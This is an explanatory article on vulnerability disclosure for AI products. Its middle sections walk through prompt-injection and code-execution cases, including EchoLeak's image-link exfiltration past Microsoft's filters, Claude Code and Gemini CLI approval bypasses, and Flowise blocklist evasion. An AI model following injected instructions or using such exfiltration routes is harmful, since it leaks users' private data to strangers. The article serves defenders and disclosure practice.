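# Disclosing and responding to vulnerabilities in AI systems and the software around them

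## How vulnerability disclosure works, and what a model changes

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that lets someone break a security rule, for example by reading another person's data or running a program on a machine without permission. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about such a weakness so that someone can repair it. Vendors do not find all the vulnerabilities in their own products, and an outsider who finds one has to choose whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. The software industry has developed conventions for this over several decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) products inherit them because they combine a model (a program whose behavior comes from training on data) with a good deal of ordinary software.

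Much of the written guidance comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or CVD, as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while the vulnerability is being fixed. The people involved keep asking what they should do with what they know and who else needs to know it, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

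### The life of an ordinary vulnerability

In an invented case with no AI in it, a company sells booking software that medical clinics install on their own servers. A security researcher testing the software with two test accounts notices that a logged-in patient can open another patient's record by changing a number in the page's address.

The researcher writes privately to the company and gives the software version, the steps taken and what they exposed. The company acknowledges the report so that the researcher knows a person has received it, though this doesn't yet commit the company to anything. An engineer then installs the same version and repeats the steps. If the other patient's record opens, the report is valid, and the company ranks it against its other work, partly by severity. The cause is a missing check, so the fix is a few lines of code that compare the record's owner with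 the logged-in patient. The company tests the new version and may ask the researcher to confirm that the fix works.

Before publication, the company obtains a CVE identifier, the standard public number for a vulnerability. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalog that the American research organization MITRE launched in 1999. MITRE and authorized vendors and coordinators assign the numbers and can reserve one while the details are still secret, so that everyone in the correspondence can refer to the vulnerability unambiguously. The company then releases the repaired version with an advisory, a public notice that names the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix.

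Each clinic still has to install the upgrade. Attackers can read the advisory too, so a clinic that upgrades a month later is exposed to them until then. This is why CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* places the release of an update in the middle of the process rather than at its end. If the company had run the booking software on its own servers, it could have repaired every clinic's copy at once, and CERT/CC finds that providers of hosted software can usually do this quickly. A hosted repair may leave less of a public record, though, because for most of its history the CVE program concentrated on software that people could obtain and run themselves, and vulnerabilities in online services often didn't get a CVE number.

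CERT/CC divides vulnerability disclosure into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Householder, Wassermann and colleagues (2017) warn in the original edition of *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that phases can occur out of order or recur within one case, since each organization that receives a report may need to validate it for itself.

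### The parties and what they want

The finder is the person or team that discovers and reports the vulnerability. (CERT/CC treats the reporter as a separate role, although one person usually does both jobs.) Finders want the vulnerability fixed. Most also want credit, a prompt answer and no threat of legal action, and some want money. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) summarizes earlier studies of bug hunters, which repeatedly found that they were frustrated by slow replies, disputes over severity and little feedback.

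The vendor is whoever can change the affected component, which may be a large company or one volunteer maintaining a free library. Vendors want a report that lets them reproduce the vulnerability, and enough time to test a fix before the vulnerability becomes public. Many are unprepared for their first report, and CERT/CC half-jokingly compares their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial.

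Deployers, such as the clinics in the example, run the product for their own staff or customers. They remain at risk until they upgrade, so they want early warning, but they also want an upgrade that will not break the appointment system.

A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that brings finders and vendors together. Householder and colleagues list the reasons to involve one: an inexperienced or overstretched reporter, several vendors, a dispute, or a weakness that threatens major infrastructure. The coordinator tries to keep the parties' work coordinated and limit harm to the people who depend on the product. One organization can hold several of these roles. For example, a cloud company that writes and runs a service is both vendor and deployer.

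### Telling the vendor, the public or nobody

The finder in the clinic case chose coordinated disclosure, which means telling the responsible parties first and publishing once they have had time to fix the problem. The agreed period before publication is called the embargo. The main argument for waiting is that most users can do little about a weakness until a fix exists, while attackers can exploit it as soon as they learn of it.

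Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a vulnerability at once, often with working attack code and sometimes without telling the vendor first. Its supporters argue that users have a right to know what they are running and that publicity forces slow vendors to act. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, supporters also say that full disclosure lets other researchers reproduce and confirm the finding, which a partial account may not allow.

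Some finders tell nobody about a vulnerability, hoping that attackers will never find it, and some vendors prefer silence because it protects trade secrets and avoids bad press. CERT/CC points out that data on how well this works are hard to get because the vulnerabilities are kept secret. One compromise between silence and full publication is for a vendor to inform only its own customers, but this is impractical for widely used or open-source software. Another is for a finder to publish enough for users to protect themselves while withholding the technical details.

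Much of the disagreement depends on how likely it is that somebody else already knows about the weakness. An embargo does users little harm if only the finder knows. But if attackers know too, each week of silence gives them more time to exploit it, and users who might have switched off the affected feature never learn that they should. Usually nobody can tell which is the case, so many finders offer an embargo with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used software, popularized a 90-day limit, and the usual deadline is far shorter once attacks have begun. CERT/CC's preference for coordination is based on decades of handling cases, not a controlled comparison, and it concedes that no formula minimizes harm in every case.

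### Policies, bounties and four easily confused words

A disclosure policy is a vendor's published rules on what outsiders may test, how they should report and what they can expect in return. It may include a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith research. A bug bounty is a program that pays for valid reports, but a vendor can have a good disclosure policy without paying for them. Piao and colleagues count a document as a bounty program if it offers financial rewards, as a disclosure program if it sets out scope and rules but no rewards, and as only a security contact if it gives an address and a few lines of text. Of the 264 AI vendors in their study, 96 offered no disclosure mechanism of any kind.

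The terms for the problems themselves are less settled. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared reporting form for AI problems, uses "flaw" for the widest category, meaning any conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An "incident" is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguishes them only by who uses them. Safety engineers say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability", which for them implies a security rule that someone could break.

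Suppose a company gives its accounts department an AI assistant that reads emails from suppliers and can look up customer records and make web requests. If the assistant sometimes misreads the total on a long invoice, that is a flaw, and a safety engineer might call it a hazard, but nobody has broken a security rule. If a stranger could use an email to make the assistant send out customer records, the assistant has a vulnerability. Once a stranger has done so, the company has an incident, and it must contain the damage as well as repair the cause. The breadth of the term "flaw" matters because a process built only for vulnerabilities doesn't cover the misread invoices. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a parallel process to fill this gap.

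### The layers of an AI product

A language model by itself only produces text. To look up a customer, for example, it writes a request in an agreed format, and another program, which engineers call the harness, carries it out. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model does the reasoning, while the harness runs the tools, keeps the memory, passes messages and records each step. *SafeHarness* (2026) divides an agent, a model that acts through tools, into the model, its tools, the harness, and the environment of files, databases and networks in which it acts. A finer division is more useful for tracing a vulnerability to the people who can fix it.

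| Layer | What it does | In the invoice assistant | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including requests to use a tool | Turns an email into a proposed next step | The model's developer |
| Framework | Supplies ready-made code for building applications on language models | Assembles the prompt and interprets the reply | The library's maintainers |
| Harness | Runs the model in a loop, carries out tool calls, enforces permissions | Allows or blocks a lookup or web request | The maker of the assistant |
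| Tools | Perform single actions on request | Customer lookup, web request | The tool's author |
| Connectors | Link the product to outside services and accounts | Access to the mailbox and the customer database | The connector's author, or the deployer for its settings |
| Stored data | Persists between sessions | Customer records, old emails, saved notes | The deployer |

Real products don't always separate these layers cleanly, and one company may own several. The harness deserves the closest look because it turns text into action. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue that much of an agent's attack surface, the places where an attacker can try to get in, is in the harness. They divide the harness into eight components, two of which, the sandbox and permissions, people often merge. The sandbox sets technical limits on what a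 program can reach, and permissions determine what the agent may do within those limits without asking. If an agent deletes the wrong files inside an intact sandbox, that is a permission failure. If a process escapes its sandbox, approval rules can't restrain it. A report that blames "the security layer" doesn't show which of these problems needs fixing.

The same paper collects evidence that a model behaves differently under different harnesses. On one test of 50 programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 2% with one harness and 12% with another. OpenAI reported that its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold under a production harness and its standing instructions, compared with a research setup. That figure is OpenAI's own and comes from a single preliminary evaluation, but both results are reasons not to describe a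 vulnerability by the model's name alone.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though the text's author has no authority to give one. The injection is indirect when the text is inside content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the attacker then needs no access to the product. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate gets the model to approve a CV by hiding a sentence in it that tells the model to do so.

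An attack on the invoice assistant can do more harm because the assistant has tools. A stranger posing as a supplier sends an invoice containing a passage that asks for customer records to be sent to an outside address. The model treats the passage as part of its task and requests a lookup. The harness runs the lookup with the assistant's access and returns the results to the model, which puts them in a web request. The leak comes from combining calls that each look legitimate on their own.

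Gertler and colleagues cite a reported case with the same structure. It involved Cursor, an AI code editor, connected to the database service Supabase through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. The agent treated text from users like commands from its operator, so a stranger's text could trigger database operations that only the agent had permission to perform.

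A jailbreak, by contrast, is input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. The person typing a jailbreak usually wants that result, whereas in an indirect injection the product's user is often the victim.

Attacks that pass commands off as data are much older than language models. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares prompt injection to whistling into a telephone. Early telephone switches took their control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could control the switch. This stopped working only after a redesign moved the signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which an attacker enters database commands in a place meant for data, such as a web form. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries,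 which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs the text.

A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without the model's privileges can trick it into using them on their behalf. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who controls the email also controls the tools, and limit the tools. He passes on a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, the invoice assistant could not look up customers while reading a supplier's email.

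### What a model changes

Researchers disagree about whether this calls for new disclosure rules, and Piao and colleagues set out both positions. One is that AI vulnerabilities are special because they exploit rules that a model has inferred from data and fall outside the usual accounts of how attackers behave. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database query or a language model. The outcome view seems right about which reports a vendor should accept, since customers whose records leaked do not care about the mechanism. It is less useful for reproducing and repairing the fault, which a model changes in five ways.

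Ordinary code follows fixed instructions, but a model's output usually involves some chance, so the same input can succeed on one try and fail on the next. If an attack works three times in ten, an engineer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

A model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so any content the product reads could carry an attack, including content from people who have never used the product.

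A company can replace a hosted model without notice and keep the same product name. Gertler and colleagues note that harnesses also change between releases, between runs and even during a run if the agent edits its own tools. By the time a vendor tests a report, the system the finder used may no longer exist. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how it was accessed and the location, but most of the reporting forms the researchers surveyed have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

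One weakness may affect several suppliers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that failures can transfer from one model to another, and Longpre and colleagues find little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to their competitors. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a notice on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. The notice covered classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. All of them are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to produce a wrong answer. CERT/CC could not say whom to notify, because the inventors of gradient descent do not run the affected products and nobody has a list of the companies that do. Cases with several identifiable vendors are easier, but they still need more coordination than the clinic's missing check.

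Retraining a model does not close a vulnerability as reliably as a software patch can. An engineer could confirm that the repair to the booking software had closed one path through the code. Training a model to give less weight to instructions inside an email makes an attack less likely to work, but David C warns that attackers have endless ways to rephrase one. Piao and colleagues still list as an open question whether anyone can "patch" a model at all. For the invoice assistant, blocking customer lookups while it handles outside mail is an ordinary software change, so an engineer can test it like any other.

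## Finding which component is at fault in a data leak or code execution

The finder of a vulnerability in an AI product often sees only the text that went in and the result, such as customer records sent to an outsider's server or an outsider's program running on the company's server. Several programs handled the text in between, and different people may maintain them. To find the fault, an engineer traces the text from where it entered, through the model, to the software that acted on the model's output, and works out who could have stopped the leak or code execution at each step.

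### Following an email through the invoice assistant

Suppose the company with the invoice assistant bought it from a small software firm. The firm built the assistant on an open-source framework and pays a model developer for access to a hosted model. One connector gives the assistant access to the accounts department's mailbox, and another gives it access to the customer database through an account that can read every record. The firm added a web-request tool so that the assistant could check suppliers' details on their websites.

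A clerk asks for a summary of the week's invoices, and one of them is the stranger's invoice with its request for customer records. The runtime trace, which is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls, memory accesses and results, shows what happened next:

1. The mail connector delivered the stranger's email along with the genuine ones.
2. The framework put all the emails into one prompt with the clerk's request.
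3. The model produced a request to look up customers.
4. The harness checked that lookups were a permitted tool and ran this one through the account that can read everything.
5. The results went back to the model, which produced a web request with the records inside the address.
6. The harness allowed web requests to any address, and the records reached the stranger's server.

The model turned the stranger's words into an action at step 3, but its developer can only make that happen less often. Instead of blaming the model, it is more useful to assume that the attacker wrote its output directly, and check which of the remaining programs would still have carried it out. Here the harness would have run both the lookup and the web request, so the software firm is responsible for the main fix. It can block customer lookups while outside mail is in the prompt, or limit web requests to the sites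 of known suppliers. The company can help by giving the assistant a database account that reads only what invoices require. The framework's maintainers have nothing to fix, since their library is meant to join pieces of text.

The test follows from David C's advice to assume that whoever controls the email also controls the tools. It can understate the model developer's responsibility, though. If the developer sells the model as resistant to injected instructions, a reliable way to defeat that resistance is worth reporting to the developer as well, even when the harness needs the more urgent repair. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. It likewise treats agent failures as failures of a whole system, in which a model's behavior combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority.

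### How private data gets out

A stranger can steal data this way only if the model's prompt contains both the stranger's text and the private data, and there is a way to send the output outside the system. A chat window can provide one even if the model has no web-request tool, because it displays the model's answer much as a browser displays a page. If the answer includes the address of an image, the browser requests the image from the server at that address, and any data in the address is sent with the request.

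Links work almost as well for an attacker, except that someone has to click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In February 2024, a researcher found that a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found inside a link in its answer. Microsoft fixed this in July. Amazon solved a similar problem in Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for company data, by no longer rendering links. This is slightly less convenient for users, but it doesn't depend on a filter recognizing every way of writing a link.

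Copilot allowed links but filtered them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot send out an employee's confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in *EchoLeak*, based on Aim's published account. The attacker didn't need access to Copilot, only a way to get an email into the employee's mailbox. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the email's instructions and put confidential details in the address of an image.

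Microsoft had safeguards at several points in the attack, and each failed for a different reason. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions but missed the email because it read like a normal business request to a colleague. Copilot then put the email in the same prompt as internal documents that its sender had no right to see. Reddy and Gujral count this as a breach of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access its task requires.

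The next safeguard was a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses for formatting, has more than one way to write a link, and the filter recognized only the most common one. The attack used an image instead of a link, so the user didn't have to click anything, because the chat window loaded images automatically. The last safeguard was the content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams preview service was. That service would fetch any address it received, so the data left through Microsoft's own infrastructure.

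The link filter, the automatic image loading and the Teams preview service would have let the data out even if an attacker had written Copilot's answer word for word. All three are ordinary software. They belonged to Microsoft, which deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. If another company had run the preview service, Microsoft could have removed it from the list of allowed services but could not have repaired it.

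Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options that keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, though its answers then miss relevant emails. The paper's own proposals include a stricter content security policy and tags around outside text, with an instruction to the model never to follow commands between them. The tags are weaker because they work only if the model follows that instruction, whereas the browser enforces the policy's list of allowed sites whatever the model writes.

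EchoLeak affected a real product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the vulnerability against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call it a real-world exploit, while Kumar and colleagues record it as a demonstration.

In two cases from 2026, data could leak through channels that few people would think of as network connections. In January the security company Miggo reported that instructions in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant write a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event. The attacker could then read that event in many company calendars. Google was responsible for the fix because it controlled what Gemini could do with a calendar after reading a stranger's invitation. In March Oasis Security reported a chain of faults in Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. A link could open a new chat with hidden instructions already in the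 input box. Claude's sandbox blocked most outside traffic but allowed uploads to Anthropic's file service, where an attacker could also have an account. Anthropic could change both how the site filled the input box and what the sandbox let through.

Some leaks come from a decades-old kind of fault and need no clever way to get data out. LangChain, a widely used framework, includes components that search for files or load them from a folder the developer has chosen. OSV's advisory *GHSA-gr75-jv2w-4656* (2026) concerns several of these components, which did not consistently keep a requested path inside that folder, so a request could reach files elsewhere on the machine. The framework's maintainers can fix this by checking where each path actually leads and refusing anything outside the folder, whether a person or a model made the request.

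### How generated text becomes a program

Remote code execution means that an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine over a network. A model only produces text, so for this to happen, another program has to run that text as an operating system command or as source code, or rebuild a saved object from it in memory.

*Generative AI Models* (2024) gives a simple example, with source code, of a web application that solves mathematical problems. The application passes the user's question to a model, which writes code for the calculation, and then runs that code. According to the paper, an attacker could word a question so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database or return its contents. The application would run that code too, because nothing in its design separates running a calculation from running anything else, so its developer has to add that separation.

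Flowise, a tool for building language-model applications by dragging blocks around a screen, had a similar design with one check added. Its CSV Agent answers questions about a table of data by having a model write a short Python program. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) records the vulnerability in *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026). Before version 3.1.3, Flowise checked the generated program against a list of forbidden code and then ran it without a sandbox. A prompt injection could make the model write a program that passed the check and then had all the rights of the account running Flowise. An attacker didn't have to log in, according to the advisory text from Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which found the vulnerability, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026).

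The Zero Day Initiative attributes the problem to insufficient cleaning of untrusted data before it enters the prompt, which is the usual diagnosis for code injection. But this is the part maintainers are least able to fix, because a prompt has no equivalent of the parameterised query and no filter can reliably remove every instruction from it. The blocklist and the missing sandbox are better places to look. The blocklist has a poor record. GitLab's *CVE-2026-70470* (2026), published the same day, reports that another way past the same validator reopened two routes Flowise had already patched. A sandbox limits what any program can reach, so maintainers don't have to anticipate every dangerous program, as they do with a blocklist.

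Flowise's maintainers are responsible for fixing the code. Anyone who runs a copy also has to install version 3.1.3, because the maintainers can't access those machines.

Saved objects are harder to spot in a trace. Programs often turn an object in memory into text (serialization) and rebuild it later (deserialization). The text specifies what kind of object to build and with which settings, so anyone who can supply the text gains some control over the program that reads it. LangChain uses a reserved key to distinguish its own saved objects from ordinary data. GCVE's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025) reproduces the maintainers' December 2025 advisory on CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in two functions that did not neutralize this key when saving outside data that contained it. When LangChain loaded the data again, it treated an attacker's text as one of its own objects.

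The model is part of the attack path because its reply can include fields of extra information, which an attacker can influence through prompt injection. Some of LangChain's streaming functions, which pass on a reply piece by piece, saved and reloaded these fields internally. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if its developer had written no code to load outside data.

The consequences were serious but narrower than arbitrary code execution. An attacker could obtain secrets, such as API keys for paid services, because LangChain by default let a saved object read them from the machine's environment. An attacker could also make LangChain create objects of types on a pre-approved list, some of which might make network calls or access files when created. LangChain already refused types outside that list.

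The maintainers fixed the two saving functions in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. Retraining a model would not have supplied the step that was missing from those functions. The maintainers also changed the defaults, so that LangChain now rebuilds fewer types of object, no longer loads secrets automatically and rejects a kind of template that can run code. These defaults break some existing applications, whose developers must now list the objects they need. Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* describes a later vulnerability, CVE-2026-44843, in which older parts of LangChain still allowed more types of object than they needed.

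### Coding agents and misplaced trust

A coding agent routinely issues commands as it reads a software project, edits its files and runs programs on it. Many projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, start such an agent automatically when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request). On a public project, that person can be a stranger. The agent works on a temporary machine called a runner, which often holds access keys for the project. The stranger's text therefore reaches a program that can run commands on the same machine as the keys.

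At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed how an attacker could exploit this arrangement in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own code repository with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame a careless user. He found that in all three, the product marked something as safe at one stage, and a later component used it with more power than the original decision accounted for.

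Anthropic's Claude Code ran 23 checks on each command. The checks allowed an option for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, because they treated it as harmless text, but Git read it as the location of a program and ran that program. Anthropic responded by removing the agent's command-line access. Meged then extracted secrets through commands that Claude Code approved automatically because they only read data. After another patch, he found a third route, through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

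Anthropic's advisory, which appears in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), describes the third route. The fault was that Claude Code's web tool had approved the entire Hugging Face site in advance, including untrusted pages that an attacker could create. Hugging Face counts downloads, so a chosen pattern of requests could leak a secret through the download counts. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163, which most users received through automatic updates. An engineer who looked up only this CVE identifier would learn about the data leak but not the earlier code execution in the same product.

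The published accounts of Google's Gemini CLI differ more. In Witts's account, Gemini CLI removed secrets from the environment of each command it started, but the command could still read them from the process that had started it. Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), describes two other faults:

- In automated runs, Gemini CLI trusted whatever folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, even when a stranger had submitted the contents.
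- In a mode that skips requests for approval, it ignored the detailed list of permitted commands. Permission to run one harmless command became permission to run any command.

The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, so it may combine separate findings. The CVE record came two months later, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) describes only code that ran from a stranger's settings file before the sandbox started. All the faults are in the harness, but anyone checking that a repair is complete would need to read all three accounts.

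Google's fix, in version 0.39.1, requires someone to trust a folder explicitly and applies the list of permitted commands in every mode. Automated jobs that relied on the old behavior no longer load their settings, and each deployer has to decide whether the job reads only contributions from trusted people or needs stricter limits.

SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes a workflow that ran OpenAI's Codex twice to look for duplicate issues. Both runs shared a folder, so an attacker could use the first run to write a file of instructions there, and the second run, which had greater privileges, loaded the file as trusted. OpenAI moved the two runs into isolated jobs and documented the file as an untrusted input. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, notes that these changes protected OpenAI's own repository but that organizations with similar multi-stage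 workflows may still be vulnerable. In those organizations, whoever wrote the workflow, often their own staff, is responsible for the fault.

Anthropic's and Google's advisories confirm serious faults in their harnesses, but not every step of Meged's attacks. The details about Codex come from press coverage of Novee's research. No vendor in these accounts fixed the problem by retraining its model. Meged advises deployers to "read the defaults, not the documentation", and to trace every label such as "safe" or "read-only" to the component that eventually relies on it.

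### How widespread these faults are

Before coding agents became common, Liu, Deng and colleagues searched the source code of frameworks for paths from a function that accepts a prompt to one that executes code, then tested whether public applications could be attacked along those paths (*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, 2024). *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports that an early version of the study found 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution. Of the 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable, 16 to remote code execution and one to SQL injection.

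The study looked for applications that might run generated code, so its figure of one in three isn't a failure rate for AI products in general. The software has also changed a great deal since 2023, but the fault has persisted, and Flowise was still repairing it in August 2026.

A newer study covers a wider range of software. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, examined 688 GitHub repositories of what they call AI infrastructure, meaning reusable software for training models, serving them to users and running agents. They also collected 251 vulnerabilities that researchers and vendors had disclosed since January 2024 in 18 projects. For 232 of these, the public details were sufficient to show how an attacker could trigger the fault. The strongest patterns that recurred across projects were familiar ones:

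| Recurring fault | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around access controls | 13 | 4 |
| Servers that fetch an address chosen by an attacker | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

Many data leaks and code executions in AI systems do not involve the model's output. LLaMA-Factory, a tool for further training existing models, let users supply the location of an adapter, a small file that modifies a model. The software fetched the file and deserialized it without a safety check, so a malicious file could run code on the machine. Dong and colleagues found the same weakness in another training tool, ms-swift, where the data reached the loading step by a different route. An engineer tracing an "AI vulnerability" should therefore check early whether the model was involved. If it was not, the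 engineer can rule out prompt injection and investigate the problem as an ordinary software vulnerability.

These counts show which faults recur, but they don't reliably measure how common each fault is. All 251 vulnerabilities come from 18 projects, and popular projects will produce more disclosures than obscure ones because more people examine them. Many faults in hosted products are also likely to be missing.

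### Matching the fault to an owner

Sorting cases by the component that failed shows a finder where to send the report. When a row lists two owners, a new version from the vendor is usually not enough, because a deployer or an application developer must also install it or change a setting.

| Fault | Example | Who can fix it | Type of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model follows instructions inside content it reads | Invoice assistant, EchoLeak | Model developer | Training and classifiers, which lower the odds but don't close the route |
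| Private data and a stranger's text share one prompt | EchoLeak | Maker of the assistant; deployer, where the product has a setting for it | Keep outside content apart or withdraw access while the model reads it |
| Tool has more access than its task needs | Invoice assistant | Maker of the assistant; deployer for account rights | Narrower permissions, enforced in code |
| Display or proxy sends data out | EchoLeak | Maker of the chat window; operator of the proxy | Block automatic loading, shorten the list of trusted sites |
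| Application runs generated code without isolation | Flowise | Framework maintainers; deployers must upgrade | Sandbox, with validation as a second barrier |
| Framework mistakes outside data for a trusted object | LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Framework maintainers; application developers must upgrade | Correct the saving functions, restrict what loading can build |
| File request escapes its folder | LangChain file components | Framework maintainers; application developers must upgrade | Check where the path really leads |
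| Harness approves too much in advance | Claude Code | Harness vendor | Approve specific pages, not a whole site |
| Harness trusts a stranger's folder or ignores its own command list | Gemini CLI | Harness vendor; deployers must review their workflows | Explicit trust, rules that apply in every mode |
| One run leaves instructions for a more powerful run | Codex workflow | Author of the workflow | Isolated jobs with no shared folder |
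| Software loads an unsafe model file | LLaMA-Factory | Maintainers of the training tool; deployers must upgrade | Safe loading that cannot run code |

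## Setting up a reporting channel: scope, legal protection and bounties

A finder who has traced a leak to a harness or a framework still needs a way to reach its maintainers. How easy that is depends on whether the vendor has already published a disclosure policy and what it covers. A usable policy can fit on one page and includes a contact point, scope, testing rules, response times, publication rights and a safe harbor.

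### The parts of a disclosure policy

The small firm that sells the invoice assistant could model its reporting channel on Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026, published on the bounty platform HackerOne. The policy has all of these parts, although a smaller vendor might make some choices differently.

The contact point has to be private, since a public bug tracker would show attackers the vulnerability before anyone has fixed it. A company can publish the address in a file on its website called security.txt, a standard format that researchers know to look for. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, argue that an email address alone is not enough for the developer of a general-purpose model. They want an interface through which a finder can report anonymously and stay in touch while the developer reproduces and fixes the problem. A small firm can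 start with an email address, as long as somebody checks it every working day.

AI vendors also receive reports about what a model says, and different staff often handle them. Anthropic directs reports of jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) to a separate email address. OpenAI (2026) runs one program for security and another for safety, and can move reports between them. The small firm could use a single address and sort the reports itself, because a finder often can't tell which kind of problem they have found.

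The list of covered systems should include parts the vendor didn't write. The firm's assistant depends on another company's model, so a finder may not know where to send a report. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward reports about the model to its developer or name the AI services they use and point finders to the right policy. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, finders must report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model to OpenAI themselves. Forwarding is easier for the finder, and the firm already has a business relationship with its model supplier.

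Eligible vulnerabilities are easiest to define by their outcome. The firm could ask for reports of any supplier email whose text makes the assistant disclose a record or contact a site without the clerk's approval. A finder can check a result against that description without deciding whether it counts as "prompt injection".

Exclusions save finders and the company time if they come with a reason. For instance, Anthropic explains that Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and that other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. Finders may disagree, but they learn the company's position before working on a report. Anthropic also warns that it will probably close new reports of ways around Claude Code's permission prompt as duplicates, because it is already working on a broad fix.

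OpenAI's safety program requires a finder who hijacks someone's agent to be able to reproduce the behavior at least 50% of the time. This spares OpenAI's staff from chasing one-off results, but the threshold is a poor guide to risk. If a malicious invoice hijacks an agent 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI would do better to ask finders how many times they tried the attack and how many times it worked.

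Testing rules keep the research from harming customers. Anthropic forbids attacks on other people's accounts and tells finders to do only what is needed to prove the vulnerability exists. If they come across private data by accident, they must report it and not keep it. Finders also add their HackerOne name to their requests to help Anthropic recognize the traffic. Microsoft asks for a marker in the test account's name for the same purpose. For the invoice assistant, the rules should tell finders to use their own mailbox and a database of invented customers. Agents also reach third-party services, so OpenAI requires anyone testing Model Context Protocol connections to follow those services' terms.

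Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. It sets no deadline for a repair and promises only its best efforts to finish the investigation promptly and keep the finder informed. Setting a deadline for the acknowledgment but not the repair makes sense for a small vendor too, because it can control how fast it answers but can't know how long an unfamiliar fault will take to fix.

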